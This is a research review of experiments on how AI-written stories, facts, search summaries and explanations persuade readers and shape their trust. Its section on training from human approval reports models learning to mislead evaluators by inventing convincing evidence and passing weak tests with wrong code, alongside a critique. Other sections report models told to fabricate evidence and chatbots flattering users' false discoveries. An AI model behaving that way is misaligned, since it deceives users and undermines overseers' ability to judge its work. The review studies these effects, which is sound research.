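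Appel and colleagues did not measure persuasion, but earlier results suggest that such a small gap in absorption would hardly affect it. In Green and Brock's experiments, the more absorbed half of the readers held beliefs about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations closer to the story's than the less absorbed half did. If absorption follows a bell curve, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. A difference of one standard deviation in absorption then goes with a difference of 0.13 to 0.25 standard deviations in belief, so a gap of 0.21 standard deviations in absorption would shift beliefs by 0.03 to 0.05. This assumes that absorption causes the whole difference in beliefs, so the true effect may be smaller.

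These results compare amateur student writers with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are years out of date. Appel and colleagues cite an experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction stories more than stories by graduate students, so the small advantage for human writers may depend on the genre and the model.

### Readers who think a machine wrote the story

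In Chu and Liu's experiments, the label saying who wrote a story had a more consistent effect on readers than the real author did. People who believed that an AI had written the story were less absorbed in it and argued with it more, and their beliefs afterwards were less in line with it, whether or not the label was true.

Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Messingschlager and Appel in which an AI label lowered readers' absorption by about 0.45 standard deviations. That is roughly twice the difference between the students' stories and ChatGPT's, although the figures come from separate studies. The label had a smaller effect on science fiction than on stories set in the present day, perhaps because readers expect a machine to write better science fiction than stories about ordinary life.

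In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, 380 readers saw no label. Those who suspected an AI author were less absorbed (a correlation of −0.18), but they reported their suspicions after reading, so a dull story may have made them suspect a machine. On the whole, they could not tell who had written what. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated ChatGPT's stories 4.52 for likely AI authorship and the students' stories 4.23, a difference that could be due to chance. Only heavy chatbot users did reliably better.

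Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label made no detectable difference to how persuasive their policy messages were, but labels may matter more for stories. The evidence for importing cheaper medicines is the same whoever presents it, but Ruth's story depends on her being a real person who took those tablets. A reader who learns that a machine wrote the story has good reason to doubt that.

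That cannot be the only reason, because readers of "Murder at the Mall" were just as absorbed when they believed it was fiction. People may dislike the idea of a machine writing stories. The experiments also differed in their topics and in the wording of the label, so the contrast between the two sets of results may have nothing to do with stories.

### Telling a story or giving facts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared storytelling with other ways a model can persuade people. In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults rated their support for a political position from 0 to 100, held a written conversation with one of 19 language models, and rated their support again. The 707 positions included letting police use live facial recognition in public and ending tax breaks for private schools. In total,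 42,357 people took part. The usual figure of 76,977 counts people once for every study they joined.

Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt asked for new facts, evidence and expert opinion, and discouraged emotional appeals. The storytelling prompt told the model to open with a short personal story about someone it had supposedly spoken to online, add emotional details, invite the user to share similar experiences and finish with a hopeful story about the future. It also told the model to "weave relevant facts naturally into stories", so it did not produce pure narrative.

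Each of the other five prompts told the model to take a different approach: use a debater's mixture of arguments, give evidence that other people agreed ("norms"), appeal to the user's moral values ("moral reframing"), listen carefully before arguing ("deep canvassing"), or use whichever of these strategies it thought best. The table shows how much more or less each prompt moved people than the basic one did, in points on the 100-point scale. It also gives the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third study, which used the newest models.

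| Prompt | Effect relative to basic prompt, all studies | Effect relative to basic prompt, third study | Claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategy | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
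| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

People who talked to a model with the basic prompt moved 8.34 points further towards its position than people who had no persuasive conversation. Those who talked to one with the information prompt moved 10.60 points further. The supplement puts the difference between the storytelling and basic prompts at −0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.23, so the storytelling prompt moved people about 8.3 points, no more than the basic one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.4, so any average benefit from instructing the model to tell stories was probably less than half a point.

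The average may hide some variation. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed four sets of conversations separately, two of them from the first study, where each person had two conversations. The storytelling estimates were −0.64, +0.75, +0.32 and −0.80. None is clearly different from zero, but they vary slightly more than would usually happen by chance. The highest estimate came from conversations that all used GPT-4o, and the lowest came from the third study. Some models may tell more persuasive stories than others, or stories may suit some issues better.

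A model might also not have followed its instructions. To check this, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o score 1,000 conversations for how strongly each strategy appeared. The requested strategy scored highest on average under every prompt. No people checked these scores, and a model may score another model's storytelling too generously.

### Information density

The prompts that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of these claims in a conversation its information density. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts for a sample of messages correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts. Across the eight prompts, information density correlated with persuasion at 0.77. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38).

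The correlation is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight prompts to compare. The models also received their prompts at random, but nobody randomly varied the number of claims. The information prompt also required models to cite studies, explain abstract ideas with analogies and answer common misconceptions, any of which could have helped to persuade people.

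The norms prompt is the clearest sign that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. In the third study, it produced 7.6 more claims per conversation than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points each, these should have added 2.3 points of persuasion, but the conversations were 0.9 points less persuasive. Many of those claims were presumably about how many people supported the policy, or who had endorsed it. Each counts the same as a claim about the policy's results but gives the user less reason to change her mind.

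Adding more claims may also bring diminishing returns. In the first two studies, the information prompt added about six claims per conversation and raised persuasion by 1.4 to 2.7 points. In the third, it added more than 17 claims and raised persuasion by 2.8 points. People may stop taking in statistics after the first dozen.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the most promising of at least a dozen candidates at each turn. With the open-source models in the second study, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra information accounts for less than 0.4 of the 2.3 points. The selected replies must have been more persuasive for some other reason, perhaps because their facts were more relevant or because they answered the user's objections.

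Other comparisons fit the information account better. Using a separate statistical method, Hackenburg and colleagues chose the combinations of model, prompt and training that they expected to persuade people most. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims for the average conversation. The same slope would explain about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. The results also held when they replaced the count of claims with people's ratings of how much they had learned. But people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say that they learned a lot.

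### Persuasive facts that are wrong

The models' claims became less accurate as the number of claims rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated every claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with human fact-checkers' ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. The table shows how the share of accurate claims fell when the models used the information prompt.

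| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The number of errors grew much faster than these percentages suggest. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. A user who received the information-heavy version would therefore have read roughly ten inaccurate claims instead of about two, but also around 16 accurate ones instead of 8, so it is hard to say whether she was better or worse informed.

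The errors do not seem to have persuaded people. In the third study, conditions with more claims were more persuasive, by 0.31 points per claim, but inaccurate claims contributed almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever a lie would be more persuasive than the truth. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

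A likely explanation is that a model asked at every turn for new and striking evidence on the same narrow question runs out of well-established facts and has to go beyond them. The user can see that Ruth, as one retired teacher, is weak evidence, but an invented percentage looks exactly like a real one.

### Conversations and single messages

Some people in these studies read one 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points more, respectively, than the messages did.

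A conversation lets a model answer the user's own doubts, which a fixed message cannot do. But the average conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes, which also gave the model room for more facts, and these may explain part of the advantage. A fair test of conversation itself would need a fixed message as long and as full of evidence as the conversation. The same difference in length makes the storytelling result hard to apply to a single answer from a chatbot. Unlike a reader absorbed in a page of text, a user in a conversation can interrupt a story to ask whether it is typical.

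The study setting may also have made conversation look more effective than it would be in everyday life. Most participants stayed longer than the two turns required for payment. But they had agreed to a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot in their own time.

### "Narrative" explanations that tell no story

Computer scientists often call an explanation "narrative" when it consists of sentences instead of numbers or charts. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The explanations they tested were closer to those in Kim and colleagues' experiment than to stories, so their results aren't really evidence about storytelling.

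In one study, 320 people judged 20 cases each. Half used details such as study time and absences to predict whether a pupil would pass a class. The other half predicted whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while three others also read an explanation, each in a different style: neutral, persuasive, or a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". After each choice, participants learned whether they had been right.

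One neutral explanation is a numbered list of six factors, including the person's job, education and investment profits. A propaganda version of the same case calls her "a beacon of success and prosperity" and compares her degree to a sword. Both describe the person, but neither has a sequence of events that could absorb a reader.

Overall, people who saw explanations followed the AI more often. When Marusich and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, only the neutral explanations clearly increased how often people followed the AI, compared with showing the prediction alone. The persuasive style came close, but the propaganda style did not. People who read the propaganda also took much longer to decide, perhaps because they noticed that they were being pushed.

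No explanation style detectably changed people's accuracy. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason in an unplanned analysis and found that people followed both right and wrong predictions more often. In some groups, the increase was larger for wrong predictions. In signal detection terms, the explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting a prediction and may have made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

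The lack of improvement is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. If explanations made people 5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and the AI was right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. Each style had 80 readers, so a comparison between two styles has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a 2-point gain or loss. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both found that explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones, so the evidence on discernment is mixed.

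### What the story adds to the facts

The supplement to the study by Hackenburg and colleagues makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of storytelling from that of information. The information prompt was about 2.3 points more persuasive than the storytelling prompt, but it also produced two to four times as many claims. The basic prompt is a fairer comparison because, in two of the four sets of conversations, it produced almost as many claims as the storytelling prompt (2.4 against 2.5 in one set and 3.4 against 3.5 in the other). In those two sets combined, the storytelling prompt was 0.2 points less persuasive than the basic prompt, with a margin of error of 0.7 points.

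The slope of 0.30 points per claim leads to a similar conclusion. It predicts people's average support after a storytelling conversation from the number of claims alone, to within 0.6 points in all four sets. On average, the real figure was only 0.1 points higher than the prediction. The stories therefore added little or nothing to the persuasive effect of the model's facts.

This may understate what stories can do. The basic prompt did not forbid stories, so some conversations in the comparison group probably contained them too. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI. If an AI label weakens stories as much as Chu and Liu's results suggest, an anecdote about someone the model had "spoken to" would have been less persuasive than the same anecdote from a human campaigner. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that their results apply to these strategies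 only as language models carried them out.

The outcome measure may also have favoured facts. Participants rated their support for policies, which is an attitude, and statistics changed attitudes more than stories did in the experiments that Zebregs and colleagues pooled. None of the 707 political positions involved a decision about the participant's own health, where anecdotes seem to be strongest.

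Timing could matter more than any of this. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the strategies immediately after the conversation. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment, statistics also started slightly ahead of stories, but within a day statistics lost 73% of their influence and stories lost about a third. If facts and stories in a political conversation faded at those rates, the information prompt's effect would shrink from 10.6 points to 2.9 and the storytelling prompt's from 8.3 to about 5.6, putting storytelling ahead.

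Facts that support one another in a conversation are probably easier to remember than a single review score. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first study a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, a larger share than for Graeber's statistics after one day. But that figure combines all eight prompts, so it cannot show whether people remembered the facts or the stories.

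## Answers presented as the finished solution to a problem

A chatbot uses solution-shaped framing when it settles on one course of action and makes the problem look resolved. It can instead set out what matters to the decision and leave the choice to the reader. Psychologists have no established category for this difference, so the evidence comes from related work on search summaries, corrections and the training of language models.

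When a question leaves something out, chatbots tend to fill in the missing part and commit to a finished answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a paper on the personal questions people ask chatbots, cites research in which language models rarely asked for clarification where a person would.

The table gives the wrong answer about grapefruit and simvastatin in both forms.

| Part | As a finished solution | As open considerations |
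|---|---|---|
| Opening | You don't need to give up your juice. | There is more than one way to handle this. |
| Facts | Grapefruit disables a gut enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so more of the drug reaches your blood and may damage your muscles. The effect wears off in a few hours. | (The same two sentences) |
| Options | Drink the juice in the morning and take the tablet at night. | You could drink the juice in the morning and take the tablet at night, or you could give up the juice. |
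| Ending | Keep to this routine and you can enjoy your breakfast as usual without worrying about your muscles. | Which is better depends on how much you would miss the juice and how reliably you could keep to the routine. |

The two versions mention the same two options and state the facts with equal certainty. The finished version rules out one option before giving any reasons and ends with a promise of a good result. The open version keeps both options and ends with what the choice depends on. The promise is a small difference in content, since the open version only implies that the routine is safe. This difference is hard to avoid because a recommendation is itself a claim.

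The finished version might convince the woman because it makes her feel that she understands the matter, so she stops looking. It might give her a causal explanation that she is reluctant to give up, even after someone tells her it is wrong. Or she might read it instead of other sources she would have compared.

### One answer in place of several sources

People reading a page of search results have to choose what to open and decide what to make of it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested what happens when a summary does this for them. In their preregistered experiment, 2,004 American adults looked at an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral.

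Some people saw only the results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from the same results after being told to emphasise either the benefits or the harms. Everyone then gave their views on six-point scales. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved the average view towards the side it emphasised, compared with no summary.

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
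|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries influenced all three outcomes, but only the harms summaries clearly changed intentions and policy support. Their main test combines both kinds of summary, so a strong effect of one kind can make the combined result significant.

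The summaries added no facts to those in the results, so extra information cannot explain the shifts. But the summaries were one-sided, while the results were balanced. The summaries also repeated facts from the results, and repetition alone makes claims more believable. A balanced summary would have helped show whether a ready-made answer has any influence apart from its slant. A harms summary at the top of the page moved attitudes only 0.26 points further than one in the middle, and position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support.

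Participants could not click the results, so this experiment does not show whether summaries stop people from opening them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested that in everyday life. They recruited 1,065 Americans and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. For a little over a third of participants, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. A similar number saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's conversational AI Mode.

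Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the overview clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden. Those who could see it were also 33% more likely to click on nothing. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the overviews caused the difference. People who saw overviews did not make up for clicking less by searching more.

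Even with the overviews hidden, people opened fewer than one ordinary result per search. In most searches, then, they cannot have compared several pages, although they may have compared the short extracts on the results page. In many cases, the overview probably replaced a visit to one website.

Observational data seem to show the opposite. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that people who started using language models visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined the models with ordinary search. In the 20,805 observations reported in Firullo's (2026) slides of the same title, people visited about 2.1 more websites when they used both a language model and a search engine than when they used search alone. When they used only a language model, they visited 0.6 fewer, with a margin of error of about 1.9.

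People may use both tools when a question needs more research, and visit more websites for that reason. Firullo lists such self-selection as a possible problem. The slides also associate AI Overviews with 1.7 more websites, whereas the experiment by Agarwal and Sen found that overviews reduced clicks. Websites visited and clicks per search are different measures, but the results probably differ because Google shows overviews more often for questions that people would research at length anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the overviews' effect.

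*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven experiments that Melumad and Jin Ho Yun conducted with more than 10,000 participants. In most of them, people learned about a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model or web search, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used a language model wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, judged the language-model users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it.

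Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes an experiment in which 1,979 people each typed a single query and received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary in the style of ChatGPT. People who read the summary developed shallower knowledge, so the difference was not due to their having fewer facts to pass on. They also spent less time learning, which could account for some or all of the difference. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites another experiment with a similar result, in which people who used ChatGPT for research reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but engaged with the topic in less depth.

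These experiments measured how rich the advice was, and someone can write thin advice without believing anything false. Participants were also paid the same whether their advice was good or bad. The woman with the simvastatin has more reason than they did to look further, but she would still have to suspect that the first answer might be wrong.

### Whether a complete answer ends the search

An explanation can make readers feel that they understand, and they may take that feeling as a sign that they can stop asking questions. Consistent with this, far fewer people wanted to ask a follow-up question when Kim and colleagues added explanations to wrong answers. Melumad and Yun also tested a chatbot that gave live web links alongside its summaries. Once people had a summary, they were not motivated to explore the sources, and they still gained shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary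 search.

But people can stop searching without feeling well informed. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who used a language model reported learning less than web searchers did. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment rated the ease of searching and the quality of the results about the same with and without overviews. If people stopped because complete answers satisfied them, we would expect higher ratings in both cases. They may instead have stopped because they had enough for the task, or because opening another page was too much trouble.

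*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing people several responses to the same question had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they thought the system was. The study therefore doesn't show that people trust a system more when it gives a single answer. In interviews, participants said they checked whether the responses agreed. Disagreement did not always count against the system, and could even make its knowledge seem broader.

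This study is the closest test of the idea on machine-written text, but it doesn't test the effect of presenting an answer as a finished solution, because each of the three responses recommends one course of action and so is still a finished answer. The study also measured people's impressions of the system, and people might have acted differently without those impressions changing.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case of a question seeming settled too early. It addresses people who believe, after long conversations with a language model, that they have made an important discovery. The model may have put their ideas into mathematical form and confirmed that the result matters. It may even have told them that their doubts show the idea is valid, which gives them a reason to stop checking when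 those doubts should have led them to continue.

The post advises these people to show their work to a different model, with memory turned off and without saying whose work it is, and to decide how much weight to give its verdict before reading it. It warns them against taking a critical verdict back to the first model, because that model may persuade them that the criticism is wrong. The post contends that many more people have fooled themselves than have made real discoveries, but it gives no count of either group, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

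### Why a bare denial often fails

A causal account can still influence people after it has been withdrawn. In Johnson and Seifert (1993), *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, students read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that oil paint and gas cylinders were carelessly stored in a closet near a short circuit. Some students later read that the closet had been empty. All the students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and a coder counted the answers that fit the paint-and-gas explanation.

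In the first experiment, with 61 students, those who had read the correction gave 3.40 such answers on average, slightly fewer than the 3.88 from students who had not. 80% of the corrected group remembered the correction. A third group, who read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, gave only 1.13 such answers. They remembered the shop's contents well when asked, so students relied on the materials when these could explain the fire, not just because they had them in mind.

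The second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether a different explanation would help. One group read only that the closet was empty. Another also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The table includes two comparison groups, one that read about the paint and gas without a correction and one that read only about the arson.

| Average number per student | No correction | Bare denial | Denial and arson | Arson only |
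|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fitted paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Answers that fitted arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct mentions of paint or gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The denial alone barely reduced reliance on the false explanation, although 95% of that group remembered the denial. Adding the arson evidence brought reliance close to the level of students who had never read about the paint and gas. Johnson and Seifert argue that a denial leaves the fire unexplained, so people go on using the old cause because they have no other.

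Even so, students who read about arson mentioned the paint and gas directly about as often as the others did. The new explanation gave them another answer to the questions, which may have lowered the first count without fully removing the old belief. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, again found that a plausible alternative cause reduced the influence of the false information. Warning people in advance also helps somewhat. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about this effect reduced it more than a general reminder that facts often go unchecked.

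A pharmacist who only tells the woman that the morning-and-night routine is unsafe may leave her relying on it. Adding that the enzyme won't have recovered by bedtime would probably help more. But the arson explanation worked because it gave a plausible cause, and a plausible cause can be false. A chatbot that corrects a mistake with another complete explanation may therefore leave the reader just as wrong and harder to correct.

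These experiments were about corrections, and they compared different causes rather than different ways of presenting the same cause. They suggest that people could find a finished answer hard to give up, but not that they find it more believable than an open answer when they first read it.

### Training models on human approval

Training may be the reason some answers look finished. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. If the people judging the answers miss mistakes, training can reward answers that only look right.

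In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened in two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In the second task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated how the students who would judge the programs usually checked them, with only two or three simple tests of their own.

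Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it. None of them knew whether the output came from the model before or after this training.

| | Reading, specific judgements | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
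| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more accurate. In one version of the reading task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

These figures also show, roughly, where the extra approval went. If the outputs' accuracy did not change at all, then

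change in approval − change in errors = 2 × change in the share of outputs that were right and accepted.

This share fell by 4.8 points in the first version of the reading task, rose by 1.0 in the second, and stayed level in programming. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs. Training seems to have lowered *d*′ and made people readier to accept answers, whereas the explanations and longer answers in earlier experiments mainly had the second effect.

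Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, and wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote. In these respects the outputs looked more finished. But the wrong programs were harder to read, which forced students to rely on their tests, so ease of reading cannot explain why those programs fooled people.

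Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training produced these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they add that they do not dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

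The bugs do not change the finding that the evaluators accepted more wrong outputs, but it is unclear whether models trained in the usual way would mislead people as much. The models studied were also small ones from 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### When the remedy is unwelcome

A definite solution can also make an answer less believable. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike its remedy. In one of their experiments, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then evaluated a policy response. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy emphasised regulation, such as a carbon tax, compared with 55% when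 it emphasised the free market. The type of policy made no difference among Democrats.

Another experiment found a similar reaction among people on the left. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Dislike of a remedy therefore seems to affect how people across the political spectrum judge the problem.

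The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. The climate experiment's difference of 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way even if the experiment had included 188 Republicans and no Democrats, so the true margin must be wider. A Republican who says that the temperature forecast is too high may also be partly expressing opposition to the tax.

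If the same reaction occurs with medical advice, presenting an answer as the solution could make the woman more likely to accept the wrong answer about grapefruit and less likely to accept the right one. She enjoys grapefruit, and only the right answer requires her to give it up. An open answer that mentions both options might provoke less resistance, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### An experiment that would test the framing directly

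There appears to be no published experiment comparing how readers judge the same machine answers when written as finished solutions and as open considerations. A suitable experiment would vary whether an answer is finished or open, whether it is a story or plain exposition, and whether its content is true or false, giving eight versions for each question. The finished and open versions would make the same claims at about the same length. Each reader would see only one version per question, and the experiment would need many questions.

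Readers would accept or reject each answer, then rate how well they understood the matter and how many questions they still had. For a random half of the answers, they could open sources before deciding. Later, everyone who had read a false answer would receive a correction that either only denied the answer or also gave the true cause. They would then say what they planned to do. The table shows the result that would support each mechanism.

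| Mechanism | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A complete answer satisfies the reader | Finished answers raise the feeling of understanding, and acceptance rises for true and false answers even when there are no sources to open. |
| One answer replaces comparison | Readers open fewer sources after a finished answer. They accept more false answers than readers of the open version, but only when sources are available. |
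| A causal account fills a gap | After a bare denial, readers of finished false answers keep to the false plan more often than readers of open ones. Supplying the true cause removes most of that difference. |

The prediction about gaps applies only after a correction, because both formats contain the same causal facts. Once the answer is corrected, readers of the finished version have no plan left, whereas readers of the open version already know of another option.

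Including stories would show whether the format matters apart from the narrative. Ruth's story could end with her routine as the answer to everyone's problem, or with her wondering whether she had just been lucky. If both endings persuaded readers equally well, the tidy ending would not explain why such stories convince people. The experimenter would also have to ask readers beforehand how welcome they found each remedy, since solution aversion could otherwise hide an effect of format.

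If readers accept about 70% of answers, the experiment would need about 2,600 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of format on acceptance. Discernment depends on whether format affects true and false answers differently, and detecting a five-point difference between those effects would take about 10,500 judgements. With ten answers per reader, that means at least 1,050 readers, and more if some are generally more trusting than others. Testing whether that difference changes by five points between stories and exposition would take about 42,000 judgements.

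## Whether readers judge better with feedback and experience

People who use a chatbot every day have many chances to learn how far to trust it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of users, describes a loop in which people decide whether to trust an answer, act on it, reflect on the outcome and adjust their trust. But the outcome may reveal very little about whether the answer was right. If the woman taking simvastatin follows the wrong answer about grapefruit, she will probably feel fine. Suppose, for illustration, that serious muscle damage affects 1 in 1,000 people a year who follow the wrong answer and 1 in 10,000 who give up the juice. A year without muscle damage would then raise the odds that the advice was sound by only about 0.09% (0.9999/0.999 ≈ 1.0009).

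### Good and bad advisers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn which advisers to believe. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. In the first two experiments they got 49% right, no better than guessing.

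They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, using false information if necessary. Depending on the participant, it argued for the right answer on all, two or none of the first four questions. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

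The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. A hint was a single line that gave an answer without reasons.

| Fifth question | Adviser | Feedback | Right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: participant very unsure | Model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: participant very unsure | Model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
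| Experiment 3: participant sure and correct | Model | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| | Model | No | 38% | | 48% |
| | Hint | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| | Hint | No | 19% | | 16% |
| Experiment 4: participant sure, right or wrong | Model | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| | Person | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

People followed the good adviser much more than the bad one when they got feedback, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they didn't. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong model even persuaded more people than the consistently right one (48% against 38%), though that difference could be due to chance.

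In the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question. Participants had been 95% sure of the right answer on average, but 67% of those who had learned from feedback that the adviser had a perfect record followed the adviser and gave it up. Only 38% did so without feedback, so learning that the adviser had been right made people easier to mislead.

People learned about the adviser from feedback, but this did not help them judge its individual answers. In the first experiment, the adviser answered the fifth question correctly for half of the participants and incorrectly for the rest. Participants adopted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, each adviser's record seems to have moved people's threshold for accepting its answers without improving their ability to tell the right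 ones from the wrong ones. Such feedback helps someone choose between two chatbots. It is less useful to someone whose chatbot is right 97% of the time, because 89% of users would see four right answers in a row (0.97<sup>4</sup>) and trust it more by the time it gave a wrong one.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people mostly lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, 83% of the people who disagreed with the model on the first question switched to its answer, which left little room for trust to rise. But the third experiment suggests that people can gain trust too. Compared with no feedback, feedback showing that the model had been right every time raised the share of people who followed it by 29 percentage points, and feedback showing that it had been wrong every time lowered that share by 27.

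People sometimes noticed an adviser's mistakes but still followed its advice. After feedback, participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% followed it on the next question. About 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their own answers, but 61% was still clearly higher. In the second experiment, people without feedback rated the frequency of errors at 4.0 out of 7 for the always-wrong model and 3.0 for the always-right one, but followed the two equally often.

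Participants were not paid for correct answers, and each had only five conversations in one sitting. People might be more cautious with higher stakes or after months of use.

### Human advisers and bare hints

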